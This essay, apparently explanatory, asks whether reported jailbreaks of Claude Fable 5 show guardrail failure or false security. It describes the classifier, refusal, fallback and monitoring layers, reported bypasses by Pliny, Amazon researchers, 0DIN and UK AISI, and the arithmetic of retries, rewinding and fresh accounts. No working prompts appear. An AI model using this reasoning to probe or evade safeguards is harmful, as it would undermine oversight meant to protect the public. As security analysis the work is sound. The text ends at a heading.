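# Whether a reported jailbreak shows that an AI guardrail failed or gave a false sense of security

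## How a model's restrictions work and what a jailbreak report contains

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. Companies that offer these models to the public try to stop them from helping with certain things, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A measure with this purpose is called a guardrail, safeguard or restriction. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what a guardrail should have stopped. People find jailbreaks for every major model, and the US company Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully resistant to them is probably impossible.

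When a new jailbreak is reported, the developer usually replies that the safeguard that matters held, and critics answer that the safeguard was never worth much. The two sides are often talking about different mechanisms, because a modern guardrail has several layers of them.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, is an example of such a stack. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. The two products differ in the safeguards around the model, so nearly everything that makes Fable 5 safer than Mythos 5 to give to unvetted users depends on those safeguards working.

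### One request through the layers

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Access control applies before a user types a request. The public can use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

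The request then goes to the classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, describes two stages for cybersecurity. First, a detector called a probe screens all traffic, using the numbers the main model computes internally while it processes text. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second AI model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. This presumably saves computation, because the more demanding check runs only on the few suspicious cases. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks that its own automated attackers had generated.

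The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers, and they can block a job partway through. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the same kind of classifier. It found that the classifier reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, as well as to risky keywords.

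The system's response to a blocked request depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the system sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model received it. Software developers who call the model through Anthropic's programming interface receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on this fallback. Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous in this field. When Anthropic asked each model to build working attacks on a recent version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

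If the classifiers miss the ransomware request, the main model can still decline it, because Anthropic trained it to. These trained refusals cover far more subjects than the classifiers do. Anthropic tested both models with single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, with no classifiers, gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them. Fable 5, with its classifiers running, scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. That suggests the new classifiers add little outside their own subjects, and that Fable 5 relies mainly on trained refusals for most other kinds of harm. About 3 in 100 harmful prompts got through without any special technique.

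The last layer is monitoring, which happens after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring can let the company close an account or retrain a classifier before an attacker gets much further, though it cannot take back an answer. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it catches them before anyone uses them at scale. It calls the combination of layers "defense in depth", meaning that no single layer has to be perfect.

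### What the classifiers cover

At launch Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. A further safeguard concerned requests about building frontier AI systems. *The Batch*-style summaries of the launch differ on the details of that one because Anthropic changed it:

*Behold Mythos!*, an early account, reports that Fable 5 gives degraded answers to such prompts, but Anthropic's June 11 revision of the system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

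The boundary is hard to draw in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. In a later post on these classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
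| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The blocks in the lower two rows are largely deliberate. Anthropic calls them a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, based on its own early data. That average includes the many users who never raise a sensitive subject. Security researchers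 had more trouble. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post.

Because of the margin, a successful jailbreak may not produce anything dangerous. Someone who tricks Fable 5 into finding a simple, well-known flaw has got past a classifier but obtained something that Anthropic blocked only out of caution.

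Anthropic also changes what its safeguards block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that on August 7 the company retrained the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In the company's own testing, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and the remaining ones now went to a newer model, Opus 5. Fable 5.1 followed, and Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards to allow some discovery of vulnerabilities. The current version, announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has a safeguarded Fable and a Mythos for approved organisations. A prompt that counted as a bypass in June may therefore be permitted use by the autumn, so a jailbreak report is hard to interpret without a date and a version number.

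### The terms of a report

Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of the forbidden help in a domain. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks more worrying because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new way past the safeguards for each step of an attack. It also describes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only help that falls within the safety margin.

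Much of what the public knows about jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful output. The judge that decides which outputs count as harmful may be a person but is usually another AI model, and a lenient judge and a strict one can produce different rates from the same answers.

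### Four kinds of report and their gaps

The fastest reports appear on social media. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" the model, a claim that Anthropic disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the published evidence as several screenshots and a text that was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. A screenshot can show an answer, but it seldom shows how many attempts failed first or what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. It may also leave out which model answered. This is a serious gap with Fable 5, because a blocked request can still get a fluent reply from Opus 4.8. The apps display a notice when this happens, but a cropped screenshot may not include it. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and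 does not treat their disclosure as a security risk.

Other findings reach the developer or a government as a company's research report. Amazon researchers wrote one about Fable 5 that led the US government to impose export controls on June 12, and Anthropic to suspend the model until July 1. Such a report can include the full prompts and outputs that a screenshot lacks, but outsiders often have to rely on someone else's description of it. The most detailed public description of the Amazon report is Anthropic's. Even the developer may have very little evidence at first. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

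Academic papers and developers' own test results tend to report a success rate, which depends heavily on what the testers counted. Two of Anthropic's tests produced very different rates. In one, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. In the other, a public competition with prizes, people made roughly 100,000 attempts against a copy of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 and produced two successful jailbreaks, a rate of about 0.002%. The first test counted tasks completed after many tries, and the second counted single attempts by people who could not rewind, so readers can learn almost nothing about the safeguards from the difference between 5% and 0.002%.

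Repeated tries alone can produce such a gap. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and a paper could report either number as its success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical warnings that small evaluations give wide margins of error. A success rate also leaves out the content of the answers, so a vague paragraph and a working attack count the same if the judge marks both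 as harmful.

Government bodies also test safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to multi-step tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They had not reliably got it to complete a long task, and were still working on this when the model launched. Anthropic's launch announcement said only that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

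Official testers have the advantage of knowing which system they attacked and having no product to sell. Their published findings still omit the prompts and outputs, because these could help an attacker, and in this case they also omit the number of attempts. The institute warned that the time its testers needed was not a measure of how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models.

Readers of these reports will usually also see the developer's denial, and they have to weigh the two without all the evidence. They then have to decide whether the report shows that a guardrail failed, that it had given its developer or the public a false sense of security, both, or neither.

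## What "failed" and "false sense of security" each mean

A guardrail fails when it lets through something its developer said it would stop, for the kind of attacker and at the level of effort the developer said it would withstand. It gives a false sense of security when people believe it protects more than it does. Anyone alleging a failure has to compare the guardrail's performance with the developer's claim. Alleging a false sense of security requires comparing that performance with people's beliefs instead, which is possible even if nobody has attacked the guardrail yet.

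Suppose a guardrail's strength could be measured by the hours a skilled attacker needs to get past it. The guardrail is weaker than its developer claims if the true number is lower than the claimed one, and it has failed once someone gets through in less than the claimed time. It gives a false sense of security if people believe the number is higher than it is. When people take the developer's word, a guardrail that is weaker than claimed also gives a false sense of security, which is probably why critics tend to make both charges at once. When people believe the guardrail is stronger or weaker than the developer claims, one charge can be true without the other.

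A real guardrail's strength can vary with the user and the topic. It may hold against a novice but not an expert, or on biology but not on hacking. The same four combinations are still possible. The examples here are invented.

| Has it failed? | Does it give a false sense of security? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A developer says its filter will hold off skilled attackers for weeks. A student gets working ransomware from the model in an afternoon, and customers had believed the developer. |
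| Yes | No | The same student breaks the same filter, but customers had expected this and kept all their other defences. |
| No | Yes | Nobody has attacked a new filter yet. It is weak, and its users take the lack of reported jailbreaks as a sign of strength. |
| No | No | A developer says its filter stops only casual misuse. An expert gets past it after a month of work, and nobody is surprised. |

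The last example contains a genuine jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the guardrail failed or that it gave a false sense of security. Users of the unattacked filter are overconfident even though there is no jailbreak to report.

### Failure against which claim

If the developer never said what a guardrail should withstand, "failed" has no fixed meaning. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore tells developers to state their requirements as the first of five steps. For example, if a company forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with its model, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what their assumptions are.

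Anthropic did part of this for Fable 5. In its launch announcement, it wrote that the safeguards had to withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts" to bypass them, and that it expected motivated attackers, including people who could profit from cyberattacks. There and in its June 12 statement, it also made several claims about how well the safeguards worked, and refuting each one would require different evidence.

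| Anthropic's claim | What would show a failure |
| --- | --- |
| June 9: Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Hard to say, because Anthropic gave no level of risk that counts as safe |
| June 9: the classifiers stop Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking, when nobody tries to evade them | A plain request for such a task that succeeds |
| June 9, as a goal: any remaining jailbreaks are slow and costly enough for Anthropic to catch before anyone uses them at scale | A quick and cheap jailbreak, or one that attackers used widely before Anthropic noticed |
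| June 12: the safeguards make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use | Dangerous help that those models do not give |

One jailbreak can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. The UK institute's testers, for example, needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about exploiting software. Anthropic's announcement sets no threshold for "slow and costly", so it is unclear whether a few hours of expert work qualifies. Because the claim is so vague, critics can hardly refute it, and readers can easily mistake it for a stronger one.

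It also matters when the boundary was drawn, because a developer that draws it after an attack can place the attack outside it. Anthropic published the list that sorts cyber requests into four groups only after restoring Fable 5 in July. The boundary had some earlier basis, since Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. But it had also said that when the classifiers detected a request "related to cybersecurity", Opus 4.8 would answer instead. By that wording, any cybersecurity answer from Fable 5 itself could look like a miss.

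Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's exception for what other models can already do covers finding flaws but not writing exploits. Judged by Anthropic's later July list, the exploit code looks like a narrow failure, even if other models could have written it. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case.

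### "Someone got forbidden output, so the guardrail failed"

A well-known security technologist made this argument in two sentences. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, described Fable 5 as having guardrails "to ensure that it can't be used to create cyberattacks", and added that someone had bypassed the restriction within days. The full argument would be:

1. The developer meant the guardrail to stop a certain kind of output.
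2. Someone got output of that kind from the model.
3. A guardrail that lets through any output of that kind has failed.
4. Therefore the guardrail failed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Whether someone really got the output is a question of fact, and people often dispute it. For instance, Anthropic replied to the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5.

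The classifiers deliberately block a lot of harmless content, so it is harder than it seems to tell what the developer meant to stop. In its reply to Pliny, as SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic said that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Later that month, on June 30, the company used the word more loosely. It classed the Fable 5 bypasses reported by then as minor jailbreaks, although by its account they had not reached the core harmful behaviour it aims to block. Pliny's screenshots could therefore show a jailbreak in the June 30 sense but not in the earlier one. Outsiders would be more likely to accept a developer's denials if it kept to one definition.

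Counting any forbidden output as failure requires a guardrail to be perfect. Anthropic had said in its announcement that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so Schneier's word "ensure" overstates what the company promised. The argument is stronger if a guardrail fails when it lets such output through with less effort than the developer claimed. A critic would then need evidence of how much effort the jailbreak took, which a screenshot rarely provides. Matthias Urlichs, a commenter on Schneier's post, doubted that the bypass meant much, because Pliny seemed to have used every trick he had, along with experience that most users lack.

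The skill needed to find a jailbreak is a poor barrier once someone publishes the method, though, because other people only have to copy it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this by giving techniques that are already public the full score for how easily attackers can obtain them. Critics would have a stronger case if old, published jailbreaks still worked. 0DIN, a security company that keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, reports that eleven of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day with no new research. Anthropic's launch announcement seems to contradict this. There, the company reported that an outside partner had tried harmful cyber requests, each in a single message, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

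Both results could be correct. The partner tested only cybersecurity, where the classifiers are strongest, and a catalogue of jailbreaks may include many on subjects where Fable 5 relies on trained refusals. 0DIN's count would be serious evidence against the "slow and costly" claim if the eleven methods had produced dangerous hacking or biology help. The count alone does not show whether they did, and 0DIN has a product to sell.

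### "Attackers get through and honest users do not"

Another argument aims directly at the false sense of security. HEAL Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, attributes it to Pliny. According to the article, he argued that Anthropic's approach creates a false sense of security while frustrating researchers who need offensive techniques for defensive work. The phrase "false sense of security" appears there in paraphrase, not in a quotation. In the part of his post that the article reproduces, Pliny complains about something narrower: that the launch was "effectively preventing legitimate researchers from contributing their talents". So it is safer to treat the argument as one that circulated about Fable 5 than as Pliny's exact view. It needs five steps:

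1. Determined attackers get past the guardrail.
2. The guardrail blocks many honest users.
3. A guardrail that blocks honest users but not determined attackers protects nobody.
4. People believe that it protects them.
5. Therefore it gives a false sense of security.

Much of the evidence that Fable 5's guardrails block honest users comes from Anthropic. After retraining the biology classifier in August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 still "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The cyber classifier it trained in response to Amazon's report also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This is a real problem for those users, but it is little evidence of how well the guardrails stop attackers, because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attacker too.

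The premise that such a guardrail protects nobody is the weakest, because it leaves out attackers who are not determined. If 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 10 of them have the skill and patience to get past its guardrail, the guardrail stops the other 990. That prevents 99% of the harm if all 1,000 would have done about the same damage, but almost none if the 10 would have done nearly all of it.

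The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the harm would come from the people most able to get past the guardrail. In hacking, there is some reason to side with the critics. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so even fairly skilled attackers would gain from using it without safeguards. They are also the most likely to keep trying. But a guardrail can be useful even against someone who eventually beats it, if the attempt takes long enough for the developer to notice and close the account. A capable criminal may also be bad at jailbreaking, which is a different skill from hacking. Anthropic's draft scale scores the two separately.

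Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the AI Security Institute, after two years of research, concluded in its first Frontier AI Trends Report that safeguards are getting better. This is evidence against calling all such protection an illusion, but people could still have a false sense of security if their confidence grows faster than the protection.

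A guardrail gives a false sense of security only if someone believes it protects more than it does, a premise critics usually leave unstated. If everyone already thinks determined attackers get through, the guardrail may be expensive and not very useful, but it gives nobody a false sense of security.

### "Nothing dangerous came out, so the guardrail worked"

Developers have their own shortcut:

1. The jailbreaker showed only harmless output.
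2. If the guardrail had failed, the jailbreaker would have shown dangerous output.
3. Therefore the guardrail worked.

Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning in its public replies in June. It said that the genuine Fable 5 answers among Pliny's examples contained only general information that was already public, and that the technique in Amazon's report had led only to routine defensive work.

A tester may choose a harmless demonstration even when the flaw is serious. Security researchers often open a computer's calculator to prove that they could run any program on it. Similarly, a responsible person who had completely broken an AI model's guardrails would have good reasons not to publish instructions for a weapon. The public would therefore probably see harmless output whether or not the guardrails were completely broken.

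If a careful tester publishes only harmless examples, that is weak evidence that a jailbreak method can't produce dangerous help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50% chance that the method can produce it. A careful tester would publish only harmless examples 90% of the time if it can, and always if it can't, because there would be nothing else to publish. Seeing only harmless examples should then lower the observer's probability from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. If the tester were reckless and would show off dangerous output nine times in ten, the same examples would lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. The strength of this argument therefore depends on who did the testing. Amazon's researchers, who work for one of Anthropic's largest investors and reported their finding to Anthropic, were presumably careful.

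A developer can provide better evidence than the published examples by applying the method to dangerous requests and reporting how often it works. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. It also tested whether weaker models could produce the same results as the Amazon technique. That test is strong evidence of how much those particular results were worth, but weaker evidence of what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and found both extraordinarily strong, but the public has only Anthropic's account of that finding.

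Even if a model produces no dangerous output, the guardrail may not be the reason. The model may have lacked the ability, the request may have gone to the weaker Opus 4.8, or a different layer may have stopped it. And if the developer claimed that a classifier would block all exploit code, any exploit code that gets through counts as a miss, even if it is harmless.

### The demand for a guardrail nobody can bypass

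In June 2026 the US government reportedly adopted the standard of perfection as policy. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. They also report an earlier, more modest demand on June 12, just before the export controls, that Anthropic fix the particular jailbreak or withdraw its models. The White House did not respond to their requests for comment, so the exact wording of the stronger demand is uncertain.

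A developer can usually retrain a classifier to catch a known jailbreak technique, as Anthropic did, but no company knows how to prevent every jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote at the time that the issue "should be easily resolved", which makes sense for one jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts consider every current model open to some form of jailbreak, with no known technical fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, agreed with Anthropic about the consequences of requiring developers to prevent them all. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes her as writing that "no new frontier models can be developed or released" under such a standard.

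If every model fails a standard, a government can't use it to tell strong guardrails from weak ones. When a guardrail counts as "failed" whether bypassing it takes five minutes or five months, the government learns nothing about risk from that label.

A defender of the demand could answer that if nobody can build a guardrail that always holds, and one leak could be catastrophic, then perhaps nobody should release the model. The government would be asking Anthropic to withhold the model, which it can do. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public in April until it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". For some dangers, such as help with a pandemic weapon, a near-perfect standard may be right.

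That answer is weaker for the finding that set off the dispute. According to Moussouris, Amazon's prompts supported defensive work and involved no mass exploitation. She also argued that Anthropic could not fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders, because people repairing software and people attacking it can make the same request. A developer could get much closer to perfection by removing a model's security skills altogether. Some experts told Axios they feared companies would do this, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its restrictions.

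The government eventually settled for less, lifting the controls on June 30 after Anthropic had trained a classifier that the company says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

### How "99% blocked" and "bypassed" can both be true

Anthropic's figure allows for up to one success in a hundred cases. Anthropic did not explain whether a "case" was a single prompt or a longer effort, and it says that whatever still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But suppose a different guardrail let dangerous help through in exactly 1% of attempts, each independent of the others.

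If a guardrail blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. The developer's report that the guardrail blocks 99% of attempts and the attacker's report of having bypassed it can therefore both be true. The developer would have to block about 99.99% of attempts to keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%.

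This also explains part of the complaint about honest users. Someone with a legitimate question usually gives up after being blocked once or twice, while an attacker with a script can ask hundreds of times.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the simple formula can be far off. If the 1% average means that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries all hundred is certain to succeed. Attackers who learn from each block should do better than the formula suggests, and those who repeat themselves should do worse.

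Monitoring makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed attempt leads the developer to close the account. An attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the account is closed succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 1% and *q* at 5%, that is about 17%. Without monitoring, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. With ten separate accounts, the chance rises to about 84%, so the protection monitoring gives depends heavily on how easily a banned user can open another account.

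Long tasks help the defender only if the attacker cannot retry each step. If an attack has five steps and the guardrail lets each one through 1% of the time, a single run has a one in ten billion chance of getting through all five. An attacker who can save progress and repeat each step until it works needs about 500 attempts on average, so it matters a lot whether testers could rewind a conversation.

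Whether a guardrail has failed depends on what its developer claimed. If the developer claimed only that it would make attacks harder, a success after 300 attempts may be what the developer predicted. But a customer who hears an accurate figure of "99% blocked" and concludes that even a persistent attacker has only a 1% chance of success has a false sense of security.

### Whose belief counts

Anthropic opened its launch announcement by calling Fable 5 a model "we've made safe for general use". Much later, in a passage on classifier testing, it admitted that it probably could not completely prevent universal jailbreaks. News outlets mostly repeated the opening claim. 9to5Google's *Claude Mythos goes public in new Fable 5 model* put "safe for general use" in the headline, in quotation marks, and added "apparently" in the text. The full headline of TweakTown's *Anthropic releases state-of-the-art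 AI model Claude Fable 5* ends with "and it's safe to use", without quotation marks. Axios reported that the safeguards "prevent everyday coders" from hacking infrastructure with the model, which applies only to people without much skill at attacking, though it sounds absolute.

Someone who read the whole announcement and someone who saw only a headline could therefore have formed different beliefs about the same guardrail. How much each person's belief matters depends on what they would do because of it. Anthropic's own confidence mattered most for the decision to release the model. Its documents make it hard to argue that the company thought the guardrails were unbreakable, so a critic would have to show that it overestimated how much work a bypass takes. Officials' confidence affects whether they allow a release, and a hospital's may affect how quickly it patches old software. A casual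 user who wrongly thinks that nobody can jailbreak Fable 5 may not do anything differently.

Headlines are only indirect evidence that the public had a false sense of security, because they show what people were told, and many readers discount a company's praise of its own product. A critic who makes this claim should ideally have a survey, or an example of someone who dropped another precaution because of the guardrail.

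Whether the developer is to blame for a mistaken belief is a separate question. In Anthropic's defence, "safe" rarely means free of all risk. People call cars and medicines safe while knowing that they sometimes kill, and the company stated the limits in the same document. But drug makers publish rates of side effects, while readers of the Fable 5 announcement could not tell how much risk "safe" allowed. Anthropic also put the reassurance in the first sentence and the limits far below, where it could predict that fewer people would read them. By June 30 it had changed the wording, and wrote that it had released Fable 5 with strong safeguards "to make it safer for general use".

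## Which safeguard was bypassed and what lay behind it

The statement "the model was jailbroken" doesn't specify which safeguard the attacker got past or what the model then did. The attacker might have coaxed Fable 5 into writing a manipulative letter it had at first declined to write, or might have got working ransomware past the classifiers. The letter would show that the model's trained refusal was weak on a subject where it has little other protection. The ransomware would show a gap in the classifiers, which Anthropic relied on when it decided to offer the model to the public.

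Counts of jailbreaks can also leave unclear which safeguard was bypassed. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three models and reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the testing was complete. This may be steady progress, but Fable 5 also has much stricter classifiers than the Opus models. The drop from 91 to 11 could come from the classifiers, from better-trained refusals or from both, and 0DIN did not sort the eleven by safeguard layer or subject. 0DIN also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the government's export controls, whereas Anthropic traces them to the Amazon report, which described a different technique.

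### Pliny's claim

According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed on X shortly after the launch that he had bypassed Fable 5's safety layer with sophisticated "multi-agent" prompting, which presumably means that several AI models worked together on the attack. He said this had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He published several screenshots and what he presented as the model's system prompt. That text contained instructions on the model's personality and tone, its classifiers, its fallback behaviour and when it should refuse.

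The system prompt is the least important part of the safeguards. The model reads it, but the classifiers run separately, so someone who has the prompt's text still has to get each dangerous request past them.

The four subjects matter more, because Fable 5 did not protect them all in the same way.

| Subject | Layers covering it at launch | What a forbidden answer from Fable 5 would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
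| Cybersecurity | Classifiers and trained refusals | Both layers let it through |
| Chemistry | Classifiers and trained refusals | Both layers let it through |
| Explosives | Trained refusals, and perhaps the chemistry classifiers | The refusals failed, and perhaps the classifiers too |
| Psychological manipulation | Trained refusals | The refusals failed; the classifiers were not involved |

An alarming answer may also involve no bypass. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary before the user's intentions were clear. In one test conversation about conventional weapons, it answered an opening question with background on how forensic examiners deal with stamped serial numbers. The material was easy to find elsewhere and the model withheld operational details, but someone who saw a screenshot of the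 answer could easily mistake it for a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's reply and who can check it

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections are in classifiers that operate separately from the model, so getting past a refusal leaves them in place. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

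Talking a model out of a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. But those classifiers screen all traffic, so if Fable 5 itself answered a question about cybersecurity or chemistry, they let that exchange through. Either they correctly treated it as acceptable or they missed it, and Anthropic's argument about refusals does not settle which. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement as describing classifiers that detect potential misuse, "including jailbreak attempts". By that wording, the classifiers should have caught a series of jailbreak prompts on a covered subject even if the answers were harmless.

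The first-stage probe is not fully separate from the main model, because it reads that model's internal computations. A prompt that changed how the model represents a request could in principle mislead the probe too, and the exchange would then never reach the second classifier. There is no public evidence that Pliny's prompts did this.

A jailbreaker can show which layer was involved by publishing the record returned with each answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for software developers, explains that a classifier block returns a marked refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal that the model writes itself presumably arrives as ordinary text. So if the plain version of a request triggers a "cyber" block and a disguised version gets an answer from Fable 5, the disguise got past the classifier. If the plain version got only a written refusal,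 the disguise got past the model's training. UK AISI's published testing software also records these categories, so independent testers can tell the layers apart too.

Anthropic's claim that some outputs came from another model is plausible. Botcrawl, a website that criticizes the company and treats the episode as a guardrail failure, partly supports the claim. It writes that the screenshots appear to show the system switching away from Fable 5 after it detected sensitive topics, and concludes that the guardrail was active in some places and bypassed in others. That is more informative than "jailbroken" or "not a jailbreak", but it doesn't identify which answers bypassed the guardrail.

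An honest user could easily attribute an answer to the wrong model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. After one early block, Opus may therefore write every later answer, including answers to questions that Fable 5 would have answered.

The switch to the weaker model can be harder to notice in the developer interface. For about an hour after a fallback, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, without the usual marker in the answer. If a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the weaker model can continue from the partial text, so a single reply may begin with Fable 5 and end with Opus 4.8. Evaluators who were only trying to measure Fable 5's abilities had similar trouble.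 *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task.

Pliny could show which model produced the outputs by publishing his full records. Anthropic could do so by matching the screenshots to the traffic it keeps for 30 days, which outsiders cannot read. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic did not say how many outputs were misattributed or which ones. An answer from Opus 4.8 could still be harmful. Opus has its own safeguards, and if Pliny got forbidden help from it, he jailbroke Opus 4.8 while Fable 5's fallback worked as designed.

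The claim about public information is the easiest for outsiders to check, at least for the published examples, because they can look for the same material elsewhere. It mainly concerns what the attacker gained, but it can also bear on whether a safeguard failed. Anthropic classified discussion of widely known security practices as benign in the list of permitted and blocked uses it published in July. If that was already the rule in June, the classifiers should not have blocked a textbook answer about security.

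Anthropic's wider review of recent usage found no evidence of dangerous content getting through, but outsiders can't check that finding. SecurityWeek gives no details of how the company searched. If the review relied on the same classifiers that had screened the traffic, it would tend to miss whatever they had missed. A search with different tools, or by people reading samples, would be much better evidence.

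### Whether a "true" jailbreak has to be dangerous

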